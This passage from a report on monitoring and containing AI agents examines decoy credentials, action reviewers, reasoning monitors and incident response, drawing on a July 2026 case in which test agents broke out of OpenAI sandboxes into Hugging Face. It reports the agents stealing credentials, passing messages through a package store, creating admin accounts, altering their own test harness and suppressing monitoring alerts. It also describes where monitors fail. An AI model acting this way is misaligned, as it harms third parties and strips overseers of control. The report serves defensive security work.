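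| What the exposed page returned | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the defence cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing, because the defender had removed it | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented all the thefts. The decoy prevented no more, but it did identify the agent that was looking for a key, which removing the page alone could not do. The attackers were small models targeting one mock service, and their instructions told them where to look, so the 95% detection rate is weak evidence about other settings. The comparison between the last two rows is more useful, because studies of decoys often don't include an equally secure system without decoys.

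Recognising a decoy does not always stop an agent from using it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which agents continued to act on traps they said they had recognised. However, *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that attack agents recognise some decoys much more often when they are instructed to look for them. An owner's agent normally has no such instructions, though it might become suspicious on its own.

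These tests gave every agent an attack to carry out, except for a few legitimate agents in Ghifiardi's later experiments. There is therefore little data on how often an agent with an ordinary job picks up a decoy.

### Innocent use, temptation and intent

One of those legitimate agents used a decoy key, though only intruders are expected to touch decoys. It had the correct key in its instructions, but it visited the exposed page, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi counts this as a false positive because the agent was a legitimate client. An owner looking for overreach might call it a correct alarm, since the agent used a key nobody had issued to it when its own would have worked.

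An agent may also try a decoy innocently, for example because a company has asked it to find leaked passwords and check which still work. *AgentTrap* (2026), which describes traps for attacking agents, recommends waiting for later behaviour before escalating, because a first contact may be only reconnaissance. Ghifiardi, who cut agents off for 15 minutes, recommends a limited response that is easy to reverse.

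A decoy may also tempt an agent that would otherwise have stayed within its scope. An agent that gets a login error and finds no other key may stop and ask for help, but if it finds a decoy, it may try that instead. The alarm is still accurate about what the agent did, but the company created the opportunity, so the number of alarms will overstate how often its agents would stray without decoys.

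A company could estimate this effect by planting decoys in a random half of its runs. If agents try the decoy in 3% of those runs, and try some other credential that nobody issued to them in 1% of the other runs, about two thirds of the alarms may come from agents that the decoy tempted. The company can avoid most of the problem by putting decoys where it has found and removed real keys, since the temptation was already there. In the staging example, it would replace the production key in the deployment file with a fake one. An agent that tried to log in with the fake key would set off the alarm without reaching the production data.

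Even a correct alarm does not show whether the agent was drifting, hijacked or directed by an intruder, so the investigator still needs the agent's task and transcript.

A decoy can help find that transcript. If every sandbox contains a different fake key, an alarm shows which sandbox the key came from, even if the login attempt comes from a rented machine elsewhere. This works less well when agents share notes. If one agent posts the key on a message board and another tries it, the alarm leads to the agent that found the key, not the one that used it.

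### Where decoys might have worked in July

OpenAI is adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, along with new detection signals and automated tests of its controls. Tracebit reports that Anthropic already uses honeypots in its security programme and that Google DeepMind has proposed them for detecting misaligned agents.

The July records suggest several places where decoys could have helped. At Hugging Face, agents obtained cloud storage keys from a production worker, and one run reported on the message board that the keys were valid. The agents were evidently testing what they found, so a decoy among the worker's credentials might have raised an alarm on July 11, before they spread to several clusters. Inside OpenAI, the agents that read secrets on July 19 would probably have read decoys too, but by then they already had administrator rights over a cluster.

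Decoy credentials would not have detected the notes in the package store, because the agents could write them without using a credential they had found. Decoys also would not have revealed the flaws that agents exploited without logging in.

Hacking tests such as ExploitGym also limit where OpenAI can usefully place decoy credentials. An agent in such a test may reasonably assume that a credential on its target is part of the exercise, so a decoy there would flag agents doing their assigned work. Use of a decoy on the host machine or in a shared service would show that an agent had gone beyond its target.

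## Monitors that know the task: action reviewers and reasoning monitors

A decoy credential works the same way whatever an agent's task is, but a monitor can also use information about the task. An agent's owner usually has a written description of it, a record of every action the agent takes through its tools, and often the agent's written reasoning. The owner also controls the software that carries out those actions, so it can delay an action until a reviewer has checked it. A defender facing a human intruder has none of this and must infer the intruder's purpose from logs.

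Two kinds of monitor use information about an agent's task. An action reviewer is a model or set of rules that checks a proposed action before it runs and can block it. A reasoning monitor is a model that reads an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, either during the run or afterwards. Both can compare an agent's behaviour with its assigned scope, so they can detect overuse of permitted access as well as break-ins.

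### Checking an action against the scope

A reviewer needs a written scope to compare actions with. For the agent that repaired the staging server, the owner could have declared the following:

| Part | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Task | Get the staging service running again |
| Targets | The staging server and the web service's code folder |
| Permitted actions | Read logs, read and edit code in that folder, restart the staging service |
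| Network limits | Connect only to the staging server and the code repository |

The check then has five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the software running the agent holds it.
2. The reviewer works out what the action would do, including which systems it would reach and which credentials it would use.
3. The reviewer compares each of these with the declaration.
4. If everything is in scope, the action runs. If something is clearly out of scope, the reviewer blocks the action and gives the agent the reason. If the declaration doesn't settle the question, the reviewer asks a person.
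5. The software records the action, the decision and the reason.

| Proposed action | Comparison with the declaration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the staging service | The owner named the server and permitted restarts | Allow |
| Log in to the production database with a key from a deployment file | The database is not a target, the network limits exclude it, and the owner did not issue the key | Block |
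| Reset the staging database's password | The repair may require it, but the declaration doesn't mention this database, and other teams may use it | Ask a person |

The reviewer receives the action from the agent's own software, so unlike a login detector, it doesn't need records that connect the database login to the agent's sandbox. Fixed rules can check an address against a list, but it usually takes a model or a person to decide whether a password reset counts as part of a repair.

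### Writing the scope down

After the incidents in its hacking exercises, Anthropic asked the organisations that test its unreleased models to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It also asked them to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access".

A statement that the agent has no internet access can be wrong, as it was in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and an agent that believes it may mistake a real website for part of a simulation. An instruction not to go online still applies if someone has configured the network incorrectly. It also gives a monitor a rule to enforce, which the statement does not.

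Qu and colleagues provide independent evidence that an explicit scope helps. They gave agents pairs of ordinary tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent could touch. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took out-of-scope actions in 17.1% of runs without the statement and 0.0% with it. The statement also lowered the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model they tested in more than one agent product.

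A written scope works less well when it makes the task impossible. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the only solution lay outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 usually acted harmfully anyway. The effect of a scope statement can also fade as a run continues. In the replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the share of runs that stopped fell from 90% to 55% when the model had taken just one turn since the reminder. An owner should repeat the limits during a long run instead of relying on the opening prompt.

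A list of prohibitions also leaves gaps, such as the one that let Claude Haiku 4.5 send the police a false tip. The reminder in Anthropic's replays instead put everything out of scope unless the task named it. This is safer, but the owner has to think of everything the agent will need.

### How deployed reviewers decide

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer action reviewers in their coding products, mainly to replace requests for human approval. Anthropic calls its version auto mode. Anthropic's account of how it works describes several stages:

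1. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run without review.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a model that gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If this first check flags an action, the model considers it again with written reasoning. It applies more than twenty block rules, then a list of exceptions, and then asks whether the user authorised the action.
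4. If the action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

One block rule covers scanning credential stores for usable tokens. Auto mode also treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion. But file reads run without review, so auto mode might not examine the repair agent's work until the agent has read the key and tries to log in to the production database.

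The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent could not argue the reviewer into a bad decision, and found that including them made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. Without the tool output, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent looked up a job number or invented it. But leaving out tool output should help when agents share infrastructure. If an agent reads an assignment on a message board, the assignment arrives as tool output, so the reviewer doesn't see it and will not mistake it for permission from the owner.

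A related problem arises when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent takes the first agent's instruction as the user's request, so everything in it appears authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction at delegation, while the user's original request is still available for comparison.

OpenAI's reviewer examines far fewer actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that judges a coding agent's requests to go beyond its sandbox's limits. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within those limits and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

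Whether this reviewer can prevent lateral movement depends on where the owner draws the boundary. If a sandbox's settings let agents write to a shared package store, an agent can leave notes there without asking to cross the boundary. Users can also weaken the boundary. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", a programming language that can do almost anything on a machine. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation warns against such broad rules.

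The decisions of a reviewer that takes the user's wishes into account also depend on how the user expresses them. *Ajar* (2026) reports that auto mode blocked some actions when the instructions to take them were in the system prompt (the standing instructions that software gives a model), but allowed all of them when the same instructions were in the user's message. That is reasonable if the user wants the action, but a careless request can lead the reviewer to permit more.

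### How much they catch

Action reviewers have produced very different results in different tests:

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous or out-of-scope actions caught | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: 52 real overeager actions and 10,000 ordinary ones inside Anthropic | 83% | 0.4% |
| Auto-review: artificial overeager actions and real requests that OpenAI staff had approved | 90.3% | 0.9% |
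| Auto mode: one clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 coding sessions | 89% | Not reported |
| Auto mode: 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 19.0% | 19.8% |

The last row comes from the only test in the table that neither company ran. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) created situations in which authorised and unauthorised targets lay close together. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions were of kinds that never reach auto mode's reviewing model. Among the 160 that reached it, the model missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions.

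This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because the tasks were designed to be harder and an agent's everyday mistakes may be more obvious. The test also dates from April, before Anthropic strengthened auto mode with help from Apollo Research, a safety company. But overreach is often ambiguous. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it found that the reviewer had recognised the danger and then wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic's 83% catch rate is also imprecise, because with nine misses among 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

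Even false positive rates this low would overwhelm an ordinary alert queue. In the earlier example, a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 20 are out of scope. At Anthropic's rates, a reviewer would correctly block about 17 and wrongly block about 4,000, so its precision would be 0.4%. Checking every alert at five minutes each would take 42 analysts.

A reviewer can work with such low precision because most wrong blocks never reach an analyst. The agent reads the reason for the block and tries another approach, which takes one extra attempt. In OpenAI's sample, three actions in 10,000 led to a question for the user. At that rate, a million actions would produce 300 questions, or about a day's work for three people at five minutes per question. This only works if the agent respects the block, which an intruder would have no reason to do.

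#### Comparison with people

A reviewer can also block more dangerous commands than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, each tester saw one approval request that the organisers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, whereas auto mode's rate stayed flat.

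The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work.

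Anthropic also gives three examples of actions that auto mode stopped during the company's own work. In one, a user had asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. This would have been privilege escalation through a legitimate tool. The reviewer worked in these three live cases, but we can't estimate its detection rate without a count of the actions it missed.

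### Checking effects instead of text

A reviewer may misjudge an action because its text does not reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and then rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so the same command text removes only temporary files in one project but the source code and its whole history in another.

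Their system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to accept it:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's container and disconnects the container from the network.
2. It runs the command and records which files the command reads or changes and which connections it attempts.
3. It condenses the record into a short report and gives this to a reviewing model along with the task.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

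In tests on 102 tasks where a harmless-looking command ran a destructive tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks under Caper, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. Each task was paired with a version in which the same command ran a harmless tool, and Caper wrongly blocked only one of these 102 harmless versions. Reviewers that relied on text tended to block both versions or neither.

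Wu and colleagues designed both the system and this test, and they ran each task only once. Caper also did better on 682 tasks from another group's benchmark, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and 14.8% with the best alternative. Both results come from a self-contained workspace. Lateral movement is harder to rehearse because a login to another system has effects that restoring a container can't undo. Caper can report that a program read a credential file and then tried to connect somewhere, which often justifies blocking the action, but it can't show what would have happened after the login.

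### Replaying the 2026 incidents

Anthropic tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. None of these monitors was running during the incidents. Auto mode checks actions before they run, while the offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards and looks mainly for sabotage and extreme recklessness.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
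|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so it would probably have missed the incident |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped the first two incidents. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 usually abandoned the real target after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. The third incident looked much like a normal exercise, and Anthropic had told auto mode not to block the hacking that such exercises require. If auto mode blocked a steady 7% of actions, a run would take nearly 300 actions to reach the limit of 20 blocks, and the model could have done considerable damage by then.

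The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would have blocked all three incidents, but they would also have blocked the assigned work. They reacted to the opening instructions, which described a hacking exercise, and flagged many actions before the models had reached the internet. Anthropic uses neither these classifiers nor auto mode in hacking tests because both flag too much.

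The agent's written reasoning hindered detection in one incident and helped it in another. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, so the offline monitor treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. In the other incident, the internal model's reasoning revealed the harm. A company could therefore run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. This would have caught both incidents, but it could nearly double the false alarms.

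A model's written reasoning is not fully reliable, and developers can make it less informative by rewarding or penalising it in training, because the model may learn to write what scores well. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise reasoning but found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs.

#### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI reports that its current reasoning monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Agents first obtained production credentials from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11. If OpenAI is counting from then, the monitor would have paged the team by early July 10, before agents found the 14 user credentials they used to get in.

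OpenAI also ran Auto-review on some of the transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't say how many transcripts it tested. An agent needs several steps to get from a sandbox to someone else's production cluster, so blocking most of them could be enough to stop it.

#### What these tests leave out

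Both companies tested their monitors on incidents they already understood. OpenAI had also used hindsight to improve its searches of past transcripts, and its plan to monitor reasoning across all tool-using workloads came after the intrusion. Neither company reports how often the same monitors would have raised false alarms in the same settings. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If its reasoning monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, it would raise 200 false alarms for every 20,000 of them, and a real alert might be hard to spot.

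A prospective test would avoid these problems. A company would fix the monitor's settings, run it on new work, have people check a random sample of unflagged runs, and publish both the misses and the false alarms. Apollo Research's work on auto mode had one of these features, unseen test cases, because Apollo withheld some attacks from Anthropic. Across the withheld and shared attacks, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic's changes. The attacks were artificial and more malicious than an overreaching agent is likely to be, so the result is better evidence that auto mode improved than of how much overreach it would miss.

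### The effect of production prompts

Monitoring is easier if agents try to leave their scope less often. The agents in the July intrusion ran with light, generic instructions and without the software that surrounds OpenAI's models in its products. OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100-fold.

OpenAI does not publish the underlying rates or separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software. Its report attributes the reduction to ChatGPT's production setup in one passage and to that of its coding product, Codex, in another. A 100-fold reduction could still leave a problem at this scale. If 10% of 20,000 agents attacked outside infrastructure under the test conditions, up to 20 would still do so after the reduction, and the July message board began with a single agent.

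Qu and colleagues' results make a large effect more believable. They ran the same model, Sonnet 4.6, in several coding products, and its rate of out-of-scope actions ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which asks before continuing. It therefore interrupts users more often, and the experiment with paid testers showed that people who receive many requests tend to approve them without much thought.

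Production instructions could also make a model less willing to attempt the hacking that a test such as ExploitGym is meant to measure. A written scope is less likely to have this effect, because it can permit any attack on the named target while prohibiting contact with everything else. A monitor can enforce the same limits.

### Runs without a monitor

A monitor is useful only for the runs it covers. Before the July intrusion, OpenAI had concentrated its reasoning monitors on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research workloads. It is now committing significantly more computing power to monitoring and plans to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

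Anthropic had a similar gap. A security researcher's blog, ai.rud.is (2026), discusses an incident from the company's August risk report. Outdated instructions led an agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off. Those agents were also outside the company's monitoring, and one deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

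A company can make such gaps less likely by having the service that issues credentials to each run first check that a reviewer is attached. An agent started without a reviewer would then have no credentials of its own. It could still use a key it finds, so the company would also need the decoys and login checks described earlier.

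## From alert to shutdown

Even a monitor that covers every run is of little use if nobody acts on its alerts. OpenAI's systems raised alerts about its agents' activity on June 27 and July 5, before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company let the tests continue after the June alert and restarted them after the July one.

### OpenAI's record of alerts

The technical report from OpenAI gives enough dates and times to separate what the company noticed from what it did.

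| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no shutdown |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged a port sweep, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After the package store failed, responders found an unauthorized administrator account and other signs of a takeover | Rebuilt the store and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
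| July 8–18 | The timeline lists no alert | Nothing |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests linked to the package store | Began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

OpenAI's monitoring worked on June 27, but the response failed. From July 8 to 18, agents broke into Hugging Face and no alert fired. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, which is true of the July period but not of June 27. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

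The chance of containing an agent is a product of three probabilities:

P(contained) = P(alert) × P(recognised, given an alert) × P(stopped in time, given recognition)

Suppose a company's values are 90%, 50% and 80%, so it contains 36% of incidents. Raising the chance of an alert to 99% would increase that share to only about 40%, while raising the chance that responders recognise the problem to 90% would increase it to about 65%. A company with a record like OpenAI's in June may therefore gain more from better triage, the sorting of alerts by urgency, than from another detector.

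Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response, so this record comes from the company's own account. Much of that account is unflattering, which makes it easier to believe, but OpenAI chose what to include.

### Why a known source looked harmless

When the port-sweep alert fired, agents had controlled the package store since the previous evening and had created two administrator accounts. The responders discovered that agents were using the store as a message board and a route through the network. They did not find an unauthorized administrator account until July 5, eight days later.

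OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. Most likely, they had identified the source as one of the company's own tests. Security teams often close an alert when they learn that an approved scanner caused it. This is sensible for a scanner, which does the same job every time, but knowing which agent caused an alert does not settle whether its task allowed the action. ExploitGym made the mistake easier because a port sweep looks like a normal part of a hacking test, but each task permitted an attack on only one named program, not on the research network.

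Responders usually don't know who is behind a suspected intrusion, so they isolate the machine and cancel its credentials while they find out. At the water utility that CISA tested, staff isolated three machines within 20 minutes. OpenAI's staff would probably have acted faster if they had not known where the port sweep came from.

On July 5, OpenAI treated the package store as compromised and revoked the agents' credentials, but the rebuild addressed the store's flaws more than the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important the message board was. On July 6, less than 12 hours after the new store came online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. After evicting a human intruder, a security team would take such attempts as a sign that the intruder was still inside. OpenAI resumed its hacking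 tests on July 7.

All three alerts from OpenAI's monitoring fell on a weekend, as did the start of the break-in at Hugging Face. This may be a coincidence, but agents work through weekends, when the people who could recognise strange model behaviour may be away. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of behaviour require escalation, which safety, security and alignment staff must take part, and who can decide to stop a run.

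### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face had no transcripts and did not know that the intruder was a test. It credits the discovery to a system in which a language model separates real signals from daily noise in security alerts. Several signals together revealed the compromise, and the company had cut off the agents' network access by July 13.

The company's later technical timeline is more self-critical. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority as they should have, so the signals were not connected while the agents were active. The two accounts are compatible if the system connected the signals only late in the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the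 week.

Both companies therefore underrated useful signals. OpenAI's responders had a ready explanation for theirs, and nobody at Hugging Face had yet connected its separate signals.

#### Investigating with AI models

Hugging Face then had to find out which credentials the agents had taken and what they had changed. It first tried to have leading AI models hosted by other companies read more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands and exploit code. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, and reports that their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

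Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. The company finished the analysis in hours and says it would usually take days. The model helped decode what the agents had sent out. A plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, so relying on that search would have left most of the stolen credentials working.

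The safeguards had a legitimate purpose, because an attacker could submit the same commands and pretend to be investigating a break-in. Hugging Face does not argue against the safeguards. Providers could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises responders to test their chosen model on real attack material before they need it.

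### How fast the agents moved

Two useful measures are breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move on from the first machine, and dwell time, which is how long the intruder stays before the defenders notice.

| Interval in July 2026 | Length |
|---|---|
| First command on a Hugging Face worker to control of the machine beneath it | 3 hours 46 minutes |
| First command on a worker to administrator access across several clusters | 6 hours 36 minutes |
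| First credentials from a production worker to the last recovered action at Hugging Face | About 2.4 days |
| Theft of the package store's signing key to OpenAI's next alert | About 6.1 days |

Both breakout times are based on Hugging Face's timeline. OpenAI places the administrator access slightly later, around midnight. Neither interval is remarkably short. The criminals that Anthropic disrupted, who also had AI help, needed only about three hours to go from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud environment.

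The agents' advantage was how much they could do at once. noze reports 7,677 recovered actions on July 11, an average of one every 11 seconds. At five minutes per action, an analyst would need 640 hours to review that day. The agents also quickly shared what they learned. Hugging Face's production credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after a worker disclosed them.

The agents' dwell time at Hugging Face was short compared with the five months that CISA's human testers spent unnoticed at a federal agency. Those testers tried to stay hidden, whereas the agents took thousands of actions a day, which gave Hugging Face many chances to notice something. A high volume of activity does not guarantee discovery, though. Two of the organisations that Claude entered during Anthropic's tests had detected nothing when Anthropic contacted them.

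OpenAI took longer than Hugging Face even though it owned the agents, their transcripts and the package store. Having better evidence does not help much until somebody has a reason to look at it.

#### The hours after the July 19 alert

The time between an alert and a shutdown can matter more than the time before the alert. On July 19, most of the serious actions in OpenAI's timeline came after its security tool had issued an alert.

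| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a machine in the cluster |
| 16:35 | An agent creates a privileged container |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package store |
| 17:00 | An agent replaces part of the system that runs its own test |
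| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs |

Stopping the runs outright at 12:30 would probably have prevented all the later steps in the table. The responders had to work out what the alert meant before they acted, and the agents kept running for the five hours this took. Pausing the runs at the start would have let the responders investigate without the risk of the agents going further.

### Containing an agent

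A human intruder can come back with a stolen password after defenders stop the intruder's program. An agent ends when it is stopped, but another agent can use whatever it leaves behind. The agents that reused an earlier run's signing key on July 19 ran on a different model, so stopping every copy of the earlier model would not have prevented the reuse.

A company can contain an agent in six steps:

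1. Pause the run and cut its network access, keeping the sandbox, transcript and shared storage as evidence.
2. Pause its sibling runs, meaning those with the same task or model and those that have exchanged files or messages with it.
3. Revoke every credential that any of these runs received, found or created. This includes any signing key they could read and every token it signed.
4. Remove the accounts, containers, notes, programs and stored keys that the agents left, including copies on outside services.
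5. Rebuild any machine that an agent controlled.
6. Restart only after somebody has explained why the agent left its scope and checked that the same route is closed.

At the start, pausing a sandbox is better than deleting it, because deletion may destroy the only record of a stolen key. The company may also have to repeat steps 2 and 3. For example, if a paused run posted a password on a message board, every run that read the message counts as a sibling, and the credentials those runs obtained belong on the list too.

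The list can become long. Replacing the 956 secrets that agents read on July 19 would take about 80 hours at five minutes each. The list also has to include credentials that no one at the company knew existed. On July 9, the package store issued access tokens valid for a year, which could have outlasted the test runs by many months.

In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders stopped six containers that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 areas of the package store that agents had used for messages. They also blocked ExploitGym from running. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised cluster and began removing material that agents had stored in someone else's account on an outside service.

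Finding every copy of the model took longer. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the research model's family and locked away its weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more version from the same family that had received little traffic. A company cannot be sure it has stopped a model without a complete list of where that model runs. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt test runs across the company by workload, agent type or task.

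### Pausing unless the alert is false

OpenAI also now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after one of its reasoning monitors flags worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers.

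Under this rule, staff need a reason to let an agent continue, whereas on June 27 they apparently wanted a reason to stop it. If the same limits had applied to the security tool's alert on July 19, staff would have paused the runs by about 13:03, 100 minutes before the recorded theft of the secrets. Agents can still do damage within an hour, since they needed less than half that time to share Hugging Face's credentials.

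The rule's success depends on what OpenAI counts as a false alert. The port-sweep alert correctly reported a sweep, but a responder who saw that the sweep came from an approved test might have called the alert false. An alert about an agent should count as false only if the action did not happen or was within the agent's assigned scope.

Staff also have to receive the alert. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company should therefore treat a monitor that stops reporting as an alert, and prevent its agents from accessing the paging system.

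#### The cost of false stops

A company that pauses too readily wastes computing time and delays its staff. It can compare that cost with the damage it expects to prevent. Pausing is worthwhile when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + L)

Here p is the chance that the alert is real, L is the loss that a pause would prevent, and C is the cost of a needless pause. If a needless pause costs $10,000 and an intrusion costs $5 million, the company should pause whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 0.2%, long before responders are fairly sure there is one.

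If each alert stopped every sibling run as well as the flagged one, 200 false alarms during a large test could make the test impossible to finish. A company could instead start by pausing the flagged run and removing its siblings' network access, then pause the siblings if the evidence gets stronger.

Pausing can also cause damage. If an agent is paused halfway through moving a customer database, the database may be left unusable, so agents that do such work need safe stopping points. No customers depend on a test like ExploitGym, and pausing it on June 27 would have delayed one of OpenAI's evaluations. Three weeks later, the company had to rebuild a cluster and stop work on a family of models.

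### Telling the people affected

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

The link between the attack and OpenAI's agents emerged on July 20. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own evidence. According to Willison, this exchange was when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, ten days after the agents had first taken credentials from Hugging Face's servers.

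An agent's owner often has to notify several groups. The organisation the agent entered needs to know which systems and credentials the agent reached. People whose leaked credentials the agent used, such as the 14 Hugging Face users, need to replace them. The maker of any flawed software needs the details to fix it. OpenAI told JFrog about the June flaw on July 6, the day after OpenAI opened an incident.

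An owner that discovers a break-in by its agent should notify the victim before it has finished explaining the agent's behaviour, because the stolen credentials may still work. The victim may have no other way to find out. Anthropic itself did not find the January break-in until August.

### Who is responsible

MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 US state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve everything related to the intrusion. Schneier asked why OpenAI did not face charges under the main US computer-crime law and compared the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. A criminal case would have to address intent, since nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face.

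Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, filed a civil suit against OpenAI in California on September 29, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct, and that the company's employees or officers caused the unauthorized access knowingly or in "willful blindness". It wants a court order to prevent a repeat. A California law from 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

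By June 27, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using the package store to get around the network, which supports the claim that the company had a warning. But that alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and nothing in the alert record shows that staff knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices. The May and June events are better evidence that the attack was foreseeable than that OpenAI knew about the break-in, because a company can foresee a kind of accident without knowing that one is under way. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky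 ones. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and points to its published reports and strengthened safeguards.

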